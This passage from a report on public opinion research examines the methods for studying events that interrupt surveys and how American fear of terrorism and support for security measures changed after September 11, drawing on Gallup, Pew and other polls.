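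| Pretend the event came earlier | Whether the method finds effects where there are none | 14% |
| Check that people noticed the event | Whether the later group really knew about it | 14% |

Studies most often checked characteristics that the survey recorded, and far fewer looked for trends or for changes in who refused to take part. Adjusting for recorded characteristics can also bias the comparison. If a disaster leads people to switch parties, comparing supporters of the same party before and after means comparing different groups of people. Muñoz and colleagues advise adjusting only for things that the event could not have changed, such as age.

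Tests on an outcome that the disaster should not affect also need care. A study of worry about reactors might check whether worry about crime changed on the same day. If it didn't, that is evidence against a suspected rival event only if that event would have affected worry about crime. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* notes that such tests generally need extra assumptions, which can be strong.

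### False alarms and missing results

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They can check whether a method keeps to that rate by applying it to dates on which nothing relevant happened. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million such tests on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. Standard versions of the method found false effects more than twice as often as they should.

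The two main reasons were both violations of the assumptions above. The kinds of people who answered changed as fieldwork went on, and opinions were drifting anyway. The size of the problem varied considerably between countries, surveys and questions, so no single correction fits every study.

The share of published findings that are false depends on the false-positive rate, but also on how many of the events studied had real effects and how many of those effects researchers detect. Suppose researchers study 100 events, of which 50 changed opinion and 50 did not, and they detect 80% of the real effects. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they will report 40 real effects and 2.5 false ones, so about 6% of their findings will be wrong. If the rate is 10%, they will report 5 false effects, and the share rises to 11%. The share would be higher still if most of the events they chose had no effect.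 Large changes after major disasters are less likely to be false positives than small changes after minor events, because drifting opinion and a shifting sample seldom produce a very large jump.

A 2024 study in *Research & Politics* looked for signs that researchers using the method had left out results that weren't statistically significant. It collected 1,095 estimates from 64 articles, and 544 of the estimates were significant. It then used the spread of those 544 to predict how many non-significant estimates should exist. If many significant estimates fall just above the threshold for significance, many others should fall just below it. The model predicted about two non-significant estimates for every significant one, but the articles contained about one. Roughly one result was therefore missing for each significant result published, although the uncertainty around that figure is wide.

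The same model predicted that 56% of the significant findings would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. That is better than the 39% success rate of a well-known attempt to repeat psychology experiments, but nobody has rerun these surveys to check the prediction.

*Unexpected events and causal inference* questions whether the missing results ever existed. Researchers prefer events that got a lot of attention, which are the most likely to have effects, so perhaps nobody carried out the weaker studies. That could explain why so many results are significant, but it doesn't easily explain why the number of estimates jumps right at the significance threshold, which looks more like selective reporting. The post also notes that researchers have a good deal of freedom in choosing which characteristics to adjust for and which checks to publish, and that few register their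 plans in advance, which is hard to do for an unexpected event.

### Who answers after an event

A disaster can change who takes part in a survey as well as what they think. In an extreme case cited in the post, a crisis after an election stopped a survey for more than two months. Usually the change is harder to see. If an attack makes government supporters more willing to talk to interviewers, approval will appear to rise even if nobody has changed their mind. Survey estimates of worry could be too high or too low, since frightened people might be eager to talk about the danger or might refuse to be interviewed.

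In a doctoral dissertation, Müller reanalysed the Charlie Hebdo data with this in mind. The result held in every time window after Müller matched the groups on the characteristics the survey recorded. Müller then calculated how strong an unrecorded characteristic would have to be to explain the result away. In the full sample and in a 40-day window, that characteristic would have to account for more than 80% of the relevant variation, which is implausible. In a 16-day window, a much weaker characteristic could have changed the estimate considerably. Müller also re-examined 14 published studies of terrorist attacks and political approval, and found most of their results held. That is encouraging, but people's willingness to answer may depend more on fear than on approval, and these studies don't test that.

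A survey in Kenya gives more cause for concern. On 2 April 2015, gunmen from the Islamist group al-Shabaab killed 148 people at Garissa University College, during a face-to-face survey that ran from 28 March to 7 April. In *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, Stecher (2026) mapped the interviews and found that the survey teams had been moving across the country. The Kamba ethnic group made up 3% of respondents before the attack and 21% after it, while the share of Luhya fell from 18% to 4%. Ethnicity is closely tied to party politics in Kenya, so the change in who was interviewed could easily affect answers about the army.

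Support for the Kenyan military mission in Somalia was 52.6% before the attack and 48.0% after it, a gap that chance could explain. When Stecher kept only the ethnic groups with enough interviews on both sides and adjusted for other recorded differences, the estimated fall grew to about 7 points. Narrowing the time window, which helped in France, might have made the groups less comparable in Kenya, because interview teams could be in one region the day before the attack and another the day after. Stecher concludes that an unexpected event does not guarantee comparable groups. In most cases researchers have to argue that they have measured every difference that matters, as in any other comparison.

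### Possible remedies

One remedy, proposed in *Type I Error Inflation*, is to adjust each result for the false-positive rate in its own setting. The paper provides software to do this. If a survey often shows large jumps on ordinary days, a jump after a disaster has to be larger to count as evidence.

Researchers can also study many events of the same type. Interviews with fewer than 250 people around the time of the 2013 Lampedusa shipwreck, in which many migrants drowned, seemed to show that Italians became much more favourable to immigration. A later analysis used over 100,000 survey responses to study 15 other shipwrecks that had each killed more than 100 migrants. Only one of the 15 was followed by a significant change, which is about what chance would produce, and that change was less than a quarter as large as the one found after Lampedusa. This method is hardly possible for the rarest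 disasters, such as reactor meltdowns, because very few have happened, and fewer still during a suitable survey.

Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, combines the method with panel data. If the interrupted survey is one wave of a panel, researchers know how the people interviewed before and after the disaster answered in the previous wave. Suppose the people interviewed after a disaster rate their worry at 6.5 out of 10, and those interviewed before it at 4.8. The simple estimate of the disaster's effect is 1.7 points. If the later group was already more worried in the previous wave, at 5.0 compared with 4.6, then its worry rose by 1.5 points while the other group's rose by 0.2, and the difference-in-differences estimate is 1.3. This removes any lasting difference between people who are easy to reach and people who are not, whether or not the survey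 recorded its cause. It doesn't remove panel conditioning, or the effect of people dropping out because of the disaster.

Bargsted, who applied the approach to Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum, argues that later survey waves can also show how long an effect lasts. Being able to follow the same people is an advance, but by the next wave everyone has lived through the event, so no unaffected group remains. Researchers then have to compare earlier and later answers and assume that nothing but the event changed the answers.

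### Why most of these studies can't measure the fade

An interrupted survey ends within weeks of the event, so it can measure a jump in concern but is usually too short to measure the decline. The Charlie Hebdo data ran for about 46 days after the attack. If an effect has a half-life of one year, only about 8% of it disappears in that time, so a rise of 0.88 points would have shrunk by 0.07, far too little for a survey of this size to detect. If the half-life were one month, about 65% would have disappeared. Finding no decline over several weeks is therefore evidence against a very rapid fade, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the effect lasts a year or a generation. Combining many short studies, as meta-analyses of terrorism do, gives a more precise estimate of the jump but does not extend the follow-up.

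To measure how quickly a change in attitudes fades, researchers need several surveys before the disaster, to establish the baseline and any trend, and many afterwards that ask the same question in the same words. The later surveys should be frequent at first, perhaps monthly, and continue for a decade or more. Ideally they would include both a panel, in which the same people are interviewed each time, and fresh samples, since a panel misses newcomers and may become less representative over time. Questions about unrelated hazards would help researchers detect a general change in mood.

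A short series of polls can miss a lasting change in concern. In the invented example at the start of the report, part of the concern never fades. After two years, the true level of concern differs by only 2 points from a forecast that leaves out the lasting part. That gap is too small to detect with a poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. After five years the gap is 7 points, which is large enough to detect with a poll of the same size.

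Gallagher's flood insurance records come closer to this ideal than almost any opinion data, because floods strike different towns in different years. A national disaster reaches everyone at once, and after the first few weeks researchers usually have only a series of polls. They have to use other evidence to judge how much of the later change in opinion the disaster caused.

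## How long did fear of terrorism last after September 11?

Americans' worry about terrorism fell quickly in the autumn of 2001 and then stopped falling. The best record comes from a question Gallup has asked since 1995, about how worried Americans are that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. The share who were very or somewhat worried was 24% in April 2000 and 58% on the night of September 11 (Gallup, 2026).

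Worry had dropped to 49% by September 21–22, but it rose to 59% on October 5–6, just after news broke of the first anthrax case. By November 26–27 it had fallen to 35%. Over the next 25 years it moved between 28% and 51%, peaking in December 2015 after attacks in Paris and in San Bernardino, California. It was 36% in August 2011 and 37% in August 2026.

Worry about terrorism fell in late 2001, apparently because Americans got used to a danger they still expected. On October 7, 83% told Gallup that further terrorism was likely over the next several weeks, and 85% said so two weeks later. Worry fell by 16 points over almost the same fortnight. Americans hadn't become more confident in the country's security, either. Gallup's *Fear of Terrorism Subsides Despite Persistent Concerns About Nation's Security* reports that 32% were highly confident in September that the country could prevent major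 attacks, and 29% were in late November.

### Fitting a decay curve

The simplest model treats all the excess concern as temporary. With a baseline of 24%, excess concern was 35 points on October 5–6 and 11 points on November 26–27, which was 52 days later. The half-life is then

52 × ln 2 / ln(35/11) ≈ 31 days.

At that rate, worry would have been within one percentage point of the baseline by mid-March 2002. But Gallup's reading that month was 45%, and no later reading fell below 28%.

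The model therefore has to let worry level off above 24%. If it was falling towards 34%, the temporary part was 25 points in early October and 1 point in late November, which gives a half-life of only 11 days. This version also fits the readings in between much better.

| Poll | Actual | Forecast with no plateau | Forecast with a plateau at 34% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–6 October 2001 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
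| 11–14 October 2001 | 51% | 54% | 50% |
| 19–21 October 2001 | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| 2–4 November 2001 | 39% | 43% | 38% |
| 26–27 November 2001 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 4–7 March 2002 | 45% | 25% | 34% |
| 2–4 September 2002 | 38% | 24% | 34% |
| August 2011 | 36% | 24% | 34% |
| August 2026 | 37% | 24% | 34% |

The 38 readings from 2002 to 2026 average 40%, slightly higher than even the plateau. New alarms explain some of the difference. Worry reached 48% in early February 2003, as war with Iraq approached, and fell back to 36% ten days later. It rose from 38% to 47% after the London bombings of July 2005 and fell to 41% by December. Pollsters also tend to ask about terrorism when it is in the news, so the average probably overstates worry in quiet periods.

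### How solid is the plateau?

The estimate of how much of the rise in fear lasted depends heavily on one poll. The last reading before the attacks was 24%, in April 2000, when Gallup asked the question of only half its sample. The four earlier readings were 42%, 35%, 39% and 32%. The average of all five is 34%, the same as the later plateau, so if that average is the baseline, none of the rise lasted.

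The years before 2000 were hardly normal, though. Pollsters took the first reading days after the Oklahoma City bombing, and in April 1995, April 1996 and August 1998 they asked about a similar attack. The April 2000 poll is probably a better guide to a quiet year, but one reading from half a sample is weak support for a claim about 25 years of opinion.

Gallup also changed its wording during the steepest part of the fall. From September 11 to October 19–21, it asked about becoming a victim of "a terrorist attack". From early November, it asked about "terrorism", as it had in April 2000. The change may have contributed to the drop from 43% to 39% between the October 19–21 and early November polls, but it can't explain the earlier drop from 59% to 43%, when the wording stayed the same.

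The anthrax letters are harder to discount because they arrived during the same weeks, so the curve starts from a peak that both events produced. The September polls alone, taken before the letters became news, imply a half-life of about 24 days if worry was heading back to 24%. That pace is similar, but the estimate rests on a nine-point fall between two polls, one of which was taken in a single night and had a margin of error of 4 points.

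The total can also stay stable while worry shifts between groups. In November 2001, 45% of women and 24% of men were worried. By August 2026, worry had fallen to 39% among women and risen to 35% among men. Gallup found similar levels of worry across age groups in 2001, but its *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) reports 28% among adults under 30 and 44% among those aged 65 and over. Most people under 30 have no memory of the attacks, so the total may slowly fall as they replace older Americans, much as newcomers may have lowered flood insurance take-up in Gallagher's study.

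### Terrorism as the country's top problem

The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from less than 0.5% in the days before the attacks to 46% in October 2001. Gillespie's *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem* compares this with the 50% to 60% who named the Korean War in 1951 and the Vietnam War in 1967. Another 10% of respondents in October mentioned fear or the prospect of war, and 8% mentioned national security.

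The share of Americans naming terrorism as the top U.S. problem at first fell more slowly than worry. By early November it was 37%, a fifth below its peak, while worry had already lost more than half of its increase. By September 2002 both declines had reached about 60%. After that, worry changed little, but the share naming terrorism kept falling. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) reports 11% in September 2006 and 1% in August 2010. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives the latest figures as under 0.5% in August 2026 and 1% in September.

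New attacks could still lead more people to name terrorism as the top problem. The share rose from 3% to 16% between November and early December 2015 (The Washington Times, 2015), though Gallup's Rebecca Riffkin noted that such rises had usually faded quickly. People also continued to rate terrorism as important when pollsters asked about it directly. In 2010, when 1% named it as the top problem, 75% called it extremely or very important to their vote in that year's elections.

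### Did the fear erode?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined polls up to 2016 in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. They concluded that fear of terrorism had shown "little sign of waning" since 2001. The share of Americans worried about becoming a victim fell to around 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed there. Some other measures did not show even this early fall. Just after September 11, over 70% thought an attack causing large loss of life was likely in the near future, and the figure was still at that level in late 2013.

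Mueller and Stewart found this surprising, because the danger was much smaller than experts had predicted. Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States after September 11, and an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about one in 50 million. The government had spent more than a trillion extra dollars on domestic security. The killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 raised confidence in the government's ability to prevent attacks, but only for a few months.

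They consider several explanations, including the scale of the attacks, the anthrax letters and steady news of foiled plots. They favor the explanation that Americans see Islamist terrorism as part of a hidden, hostile conspiracy based abroad, an enemy that is hard to declare defeated. They compare this to the fear of American communists. About 40% of the public thought domestic communists were a great or very great danger in 1954, and 30% still did in the mid-1970s, when press attention to the subject had fallen to nothing.

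In April 1995, an American, Timothy McVeigh, killed 168 people in the Oklahoma City bombing. Worry about terrorism in Gallup polls fell from 42% just after the bombing to 24% five years later. Five years after September 11, it was 45%. This fits the idea that a foreign enemy makes fear last longer, but September 11 also killed many times more people. And the police had McVeigh in custody within days, which may have settled who was responsible and whether they would strike again. Gallup has no reading from before the bombing, so it is unknown how much of the 42% was a reaction to it.

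By contrast, foreign policy surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, show that Americans' concern about terrorism has fallen since 2002. That year, nine in ten Americans considered international terrorism a critical threat to the United States, according to *21 Years after 9/11, Americans Are Less Concerned about Terrorism* (Smeltz and Sullivan, 2022). *Steady Decline in American Concerns About Terrorism* (El Baz, 2025) reports that 55% do.

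Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of question.

| Question | First reading from 2002 on | 2010 or 2011 | 2015 | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried about becoming a victim (Gallup) | 35% (February 2002) | 36% | 51% | 37% (2026) |
| Worry "a great deal" about future attacks (Gallup) | 49% (2002) | 40% | 51% | 43% (2024) |
| Critical threat to the country (Gallup) | 82% (2004) | 81% | 84% | 71% (2024) |
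| Critical threat to the country (Chicago Council) | about 90% (2002) | | 69% | 55% (2025) |

Nearly all of the decline in personal worry happened by the end of 2001, so a comparison that starts in 2002 shows no decline. Ratings of the threat to the country started near the top of the scale and had much further to fall. The end date also matters, because Mueller and Stewart's data stop at a time when the rise of Islamic State was keeping concern high. They note that the few polls from 2017 showed concern declining again.

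Gallup and the Chicago Council still got different results from almost the same question. In 2022, 71% of Gallup's respondents called international terrorism a critical threat, compared with 58% of the Chicago Council's. Gallup's figure hardly changed between 2004 and 2013, while the MacArthur Foundation, which funded the Chicago Council's 2012 survey, was already describing a steady decline. One possible reason is that Gallup interviews people by telephone, while the Chicago Council's recent surveys use an online panel. Some people may be more willing to call a threat critical when speaking to an interviewer.

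The Chicago Council's figure was close to flat, at 54% in 2020, 58% in 2022 and 55% in 2025, but the parties have moved apart. Republicans and Democrats were almost level in 2022, at 60% and 59%. By 2025 they were at 68% and 52%.

High ratings of a national threat are weak evidence of fear. *Terrorism as a threat* (Smerkovich and Prozorovsky, 2025) reports surveys in 25 countries in which a median of 69% called terrorism a major threat to their country and only 6% said it was not a threat. But people can call something a major threat without thinking about it often. Gallup's question about becoming a victim is closer to what most people mean by fear, and the answers support Mueller and Stewart's view for the period since 2002, though the baseline is uncertain.

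### Distress

Severe distress faded further than everyday worry. For *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11* (2002), the psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver and colleagues surveyed 2,729 adults within about three weeks of the attacks and questioned some of them again later. Outside New York City, 17% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the attacks after two months, and 5.8% did after six. Nobody could have had these symptoms before September 11, so the baseline is zero and the half-life over those four months is about two and a half months. New respondents can't explain the decline, because the study followed the same people.

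In another panel survey, reported in *America Recovers*, Rasinski, Berktold and colleagues (2002) interviewed Americans in the two weeks after the attacks and again between January and March 2002. The share who counted anger among their very deepest feelings fell by 23 percentage points nationally and by 30 in New York. But the first survey asked about "this terrible deed" and the second about the war on terrorism, and the report warns that this change in wording, rather than fading anger, could explain the drop.

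### Driving instead of flying

Fear also changed how people travelled. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks, and that some of them died on the road as a result. Passenger miles on American airlines were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% lower in December. Driving grew by 0.9% a year before the attacks and by about 3% in the 12 months after them. At first, the increase was largest on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic.

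Gigerenzer estimated the extra road deaths by comparing fatal crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. He added nine crashes a month to that average because crashes had already been slightly higher earlier in 2001. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Fatal crashes then returned to their earlier level. Gigerenzer stressed that the figure is an estimate because such a study can't rule out every other cause. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* cites a higher estimate, 2,170.

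The number of deaths is less certain than the rise in crashes. Fatal crashes rose by about 4%, but driving was only about 2% above its earlier trend, so the extra miles could account for all the extra deaths only if they were unusually dangerous. Driving also may not have returned to normal after a year. Gigerenzer reports that growth slowed to 0.5% in the second winter, but this compares it with the first winter, when driving was already unusually high. If driving would otherwise have kept growing by 0.9% a year, most of the increase above trend remained.

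Attacks in Europe had different effects. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they didn't drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. Ayton, Murray and Hampton's *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* found that after the London bombings of July 2005, Londoners used the Underground less and cycled more. Over the following six months, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed, a rise of 15%, but there was no detectable rise in car accidents. People in all three countries avoided the form of transport that terrorists had attacked, but what they did instead depended on the alternatives they had.

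Another reply, *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argues that it isn't irrational to fear a disaster more than a steady risk that kills as many people. It compares an event that kills 100 people at once with a risk that kills ten a year for a decade. The sudden event does more damage to a population over time because everyone it kills is missing from the start. Over the ten years, the population loses 1,000 years of life to the sudden event and 550 to the steady risk, if the deaths come at the start of each year. This is a reason to take sudden disasters especially seriously, but it doesn't make driving safer than flying.

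Self-reported changes in behaviour have lasted much longer than the rise in road deaths. The share of Americans who said they were less willing to fly fell from 43% just after the attacks to 33% by March 2002, and was still 32% in 2017. The share who say September 11 permanently changed the way they live rose from 18% in September 2002 to 28% in August 2026. That year it was 18% even among adults aged 18 to 34, the oldest of whom were about nine when the attacks happened.

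## Did support for security measures outlast the attacks?

During 2002, Americans became much less willing to give up civil liberties for protection against terrorism, although their worry about terrorism did not fall that year. Gallup asked whether the government should "take all steps necessary to prevent additional acts of terrorism", even if this violated "your basic civil liberties", or take only steps that would not violate them. Support for taking all necessary steps fell from 47% in January 2002 to 40% in June and 33% in September. It was 31% in December 2005 and 30% in June 2015, according to Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism*.

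These figures look like a fade to a plateau at about 30%. If so, the temporary part shrank from 17 points in late January 2002 to 3 points in early September, 220 days later, and the half-life was

220 × ln 2 / ln(17/3) ≈ 88 days.

The estimate is rough because Gallup asked only half its September sample the question, and moving the plateau two points either way puts the half-life anywhere from two to four months. Support still fell much more slowly than worry, which had a half-life of about 11 days if it was also heading for a plateau. The support series began four months after the attacks, so both its peak and its baseline are unknown.

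The level of support depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2011, 71% told Gallup that anti-terrorism measures should not violate civil liberties. The same year, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that the government sometimes has to "sacrifice some rights and freedoms" to combat terrorism (*Americans less positive about civil liberties* gives the full wording). Many people evidently accept an occasional sacrifice of some rights but oppose taking all steps necessary against terrorism if that would violate their own basic liberties.

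| Question | First reading | Later readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup: take all necessary steps, even if they violate your basic civil liberties | 47% (January 2002) | 33% (September 2002), 31% (2005), 30% (2015) |
| Pew: the average person will have to give up some civil liberties | 55% (2001) | 40% (2007), 27% (2009) |
| AP-NORC: it is sometimes necessary to sacrifice some rights and freedoms | 64% (2011) | 54% (2021), 48% (2023) |

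The figures in Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) fell more slowly than Gallup's, and the drop after 2007 was especially sharp among Republicans. Republicans also account for most of the later decline in the AP-NORC polls. According to America's New Majority Project, the share of Republicans who accepted some sacrifice fell from 69% to 44% between 2011 and 2023, while the share of Democrats fell from 59% to 55%. A Democrat was president in both years, so a change in the president's party doesn't explain the difference.

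### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Pew had long asked whether people were more concerned that anti-terrorism policies had "gone too far in restricting the average person's civil liberties" or had not gone far enough to protect the country. After the disclosures, 47% said too far and 35% said not far enough, HeraldNet's *Libertarian mood in GOP wanes as terror fears rise* reports. It was the first time "too far" had led, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Poll*.

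The lead for "too far" lasted about a year. In 2014, as Islamic State gained ground in Iraq and Syria, 50% said the policies had not gone far enough and 35% said they had gone too far. The blog emptywheel, which quotes these figures, objects to Pew describing the result as a balance between security and liberty, because respondents were asked only which failing concerned them more. A person could think the government both collects too much data on ordinary people and does too little to stop attackers. When registered voters were asked the same question in February 2017, "too far" was ahead again, by 52% to 38%.

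Gallup's question about trading liberties for security shows no lasting effect from Snowden's disclosures. The share who put civil liberties first fell from 71% in 2011 to 65% in 2015, and Gallup stresses that the big shift came long before the disclosures. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) found that more people approved of Snowden's leak than disapproved, but nearly half had no opinion.

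### Airport queues and phone records

Americans still support some of the measures that followed September 11. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2026, 75% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said tighter airport security had been worth the disruption to travel, according to The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). Only 23% favoured replacing federal airport security with private contractors. Change Research's *Voter Views on September 11, 25 Years Later* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that 65% of voters said increased screening had made the country safer. Support is weaker for more intrusive screening. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) found that 44% favoured random airport searches with full-body scans or pat-downs, down from an earlier majority.

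Surveillance is much less popular. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 65% opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant. But support can rise after an attack. In December 2015, just after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 67% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats favoured warrantless monitoring of Americans' internet activity for signs of terrorism. By 2021, fewer than three in ten adults thought warrantless analysis of internet activity was acceptable, although that question concerned threats to the United States in general.

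Part of the opposition is to surveillance of ordinary people, not to all surveillance. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 75% of respondents found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, and 24% said the same about US citizens. 59% called collecting Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion, and 20% called it justified. But respondents were almost evenly split on whether they would sacrifice more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, with 34% saying they would, 38% saying they would not, and 28% unsure.

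### Threat, anxiety and anger

Worry and support for security measures may have diverged in 2002 because frightened people don't necessarily want the toughest policies. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) used a national telephone survey of 1,549 adults from October 2001 to March 2002. They measured how likely people thought further attacks were (perceived threat) separately from how anxious the attacks had made them feel. People who saw a high threat tended to support the government's antiterrorism policies at home and abroad. Anxious people were less supportive of military action, approved less of President Bush and preferred that the country stay out of foreign affairs. Most Americans felt threatened but not very anxious, which favoured support for the government's policies.

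A survey like this can't show that the feelings caused the policy views. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment about two months after September 11. They randomly assigned members of a national sample of 973 people, aged 13 to 88, to dwell on aspects of the attacks that provoked a particular emotion. Fear made people rate the risks higher and plan more precautions, while anger made them rate the risks lower and plan fewer. Angry participants were more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas, and fearful participants were more supportive of building ties with Muslim countries.

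Later studies disagree on some policies. Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, cites studies that link anger to support for military retaliation and far-right parties, but others link fear to support for ethnic profiling and deporting immigrants. Across these studies, angry people favour riskier, retaliatory action, while fearful people favour precaution, and deportation can serve either purpose.

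Perceived threat can't fully explain support for security measures. Americans' willingness to give up civil liberties for security dropped within a year of September 11, but most Americans still expected a major attack more than a decade later. Fading anger might explain some of that drop, though no survey measured both anger and willingness to give up civil liberties over the period.

### Effects across many attacks

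The broadest test of whether terrorism changes political attitudes is Godefroidt's meta-analysis, which pools results from 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. Godefroidt converted 1,733 results into correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Average correlation with terrorism |
| --- | --- |
| Hostility to other groups | 0.126 |
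| Conservative attitudes in general | 0.131 |
| Support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties | 0.164 |
| Trust in and attachment to the nation and its leaders | 0.090 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people's views on security and liberty. In Godefroidt's illustration, terrorism would move an average neutral person about 7 points towards the Republican party on a scale from 0 to 100.

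The averages probably overstate the effect of attacks, because many of the studies compare people who feel more threatened with people who feel less so, and people who already favour strict security may worry more about terrorism. For the conservative attitudes, the average correlation was 0.178 in studies of emotions such as fear and anger but 0.072 in those that measured exposure to a specific attack more objectively. Researchers have also concentrated on Islamist violence, the United States and Israel.

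The meta-analysis contains little evidence on duration, because only 22 of its 326 studies followed attitudes over time. When people were asked about their attitudes at least a day after exposure to terrorism, the average correlation between exposure and conservative attitudes was 0.084, compared with 0.137 when there was no delay. The difference just missed statistical significance, and because the delay could be as short as a day, this comparison provides little evidence about whether an effect lasts for months.

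More recent attacks still change opinion on security policy. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, used data from a website that helps British voters compare their views with the parties'. Terrorists attacked people at London Bridge during both the 2017 and 2019 election campaigns. Support for restrictive security policies rose by a similar amount after each attack, so Germann and colleagues found no sign that the public had become used to such attacks. They also found no significant decline in effects across more than 170 earlier studies. But the London Bridge attacks came five and 13 days before polling day, which left very little time to see whether the added support faded.

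### Confidence in the government's protection

Just after September 11, 88% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the government "to protect its citizens from future acts of terrorism". In August 2026, 55% did, according to Gallup. In the six months after the attacks, the share with a great deal of confidence fell from 41% to 24%, while the combined share fell only to 82%. The combined share was still 75% in 2011.

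The 88% was probably an unusual peak. Political scientists call a rise in support for leaders during a crisis a rally effect. Godefroidt found a larger average effect in studies of September 11 (0.224) than in other studies (0.061). Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) report in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* that much of the European evidence for rally effects came from outliers like the Charlie Hebdo attack. Some of the later decline in confidence may therefore have been a return to normal, but Gallup has no reading from before September 11 to confirm this.

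Since 2011, most of the decline has come from whichever party is out of power.

| Very or fairly confident in the government's protection | 2011 (Obama) | 2021 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President's party | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| Independents | 69% | 53% | 59% |
| Opposition party | 73% | 41% | 29% |

Between 2011 and 2026, confidence fell by 9 points in the president's party, 10 among independents and 44 in the opposition party. From 2021 to 2026, it fell from 80% to 29% among Democrats and rose from 41% to 78% among Republicans. Terrorists' actions do not easily explain these opposite shifts. Gallup finds the same partisan pattern in general trust in government.

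Attacks still affect the answers. Confidence fell from 67% in June 2015 to 55% that December, after the San Bernardino attack, and was back at 70% by June 2017. Trump had replaced Obama by then, so the recovery may not have been due only to the attack's effect fading.

### What happened to the laws

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks. The act gave investigators wider powers to collect and share information, but 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress therefore had to vote on them again, after public opinion had changed.

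| Date | What Congress did | Nearest Gallup reading: measures must not violate civil liberties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2001 | Passed the Patriot Act | 49% (January 2002) |
| March 2006 | Made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and extended the other two | 65% (December 2005) |
| May 2011 | Extended the remaining temporary powers to June 2015 | 71% (2011) |
| June 2015 | Restricted the collection of phone records and renewed the temporary powers to December 2019 | 65% (June 2015) |
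| March 2020 | Let the temporary powers lapse after a short extension | No reading |

Most of the provisions therefore became permanent more than three years after the public had turned against giving up basic liberties. The temporary powers that lasted until 2020 let the government obtain business records, keep wiretapping a suspect who changed phones, and monitor suspects with no known link to a foreign group. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection that Snowden had exposed, but the government could still obtain records from phone companies with a court's approval.

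Gallup suggests that the change in public opinion may help explain the 2015 reform, but Snowden's disclosures and the powers' approaching expiry date explain its timing better. Opinion had already changed by September 2002, and Congress renewed the powers several times before restricting them. The disclosures thus had a lasting effect on the law, even though opinion in Pew's polls swung back within about a year.

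The renewals may have been consistent with public opinion. In 2015, 55% of Americans told Gallup that the government's anti-terrorism programmes did not violate their civil liberties, which means many people could oppose such violations and still accept the laws. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Mueller and Stewart argue that public opinion was the main force behind the extraordinary security measures. Their claim fits the persistence of worry since 2002 better than the polls on civil liberties.

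Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can continue even after the section expires. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Agencies can also search the collected data for information about Americans, and some lawmakers want to require a warrant for those searches. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), so officials have a strong reason to keep it regardless of public opinion.

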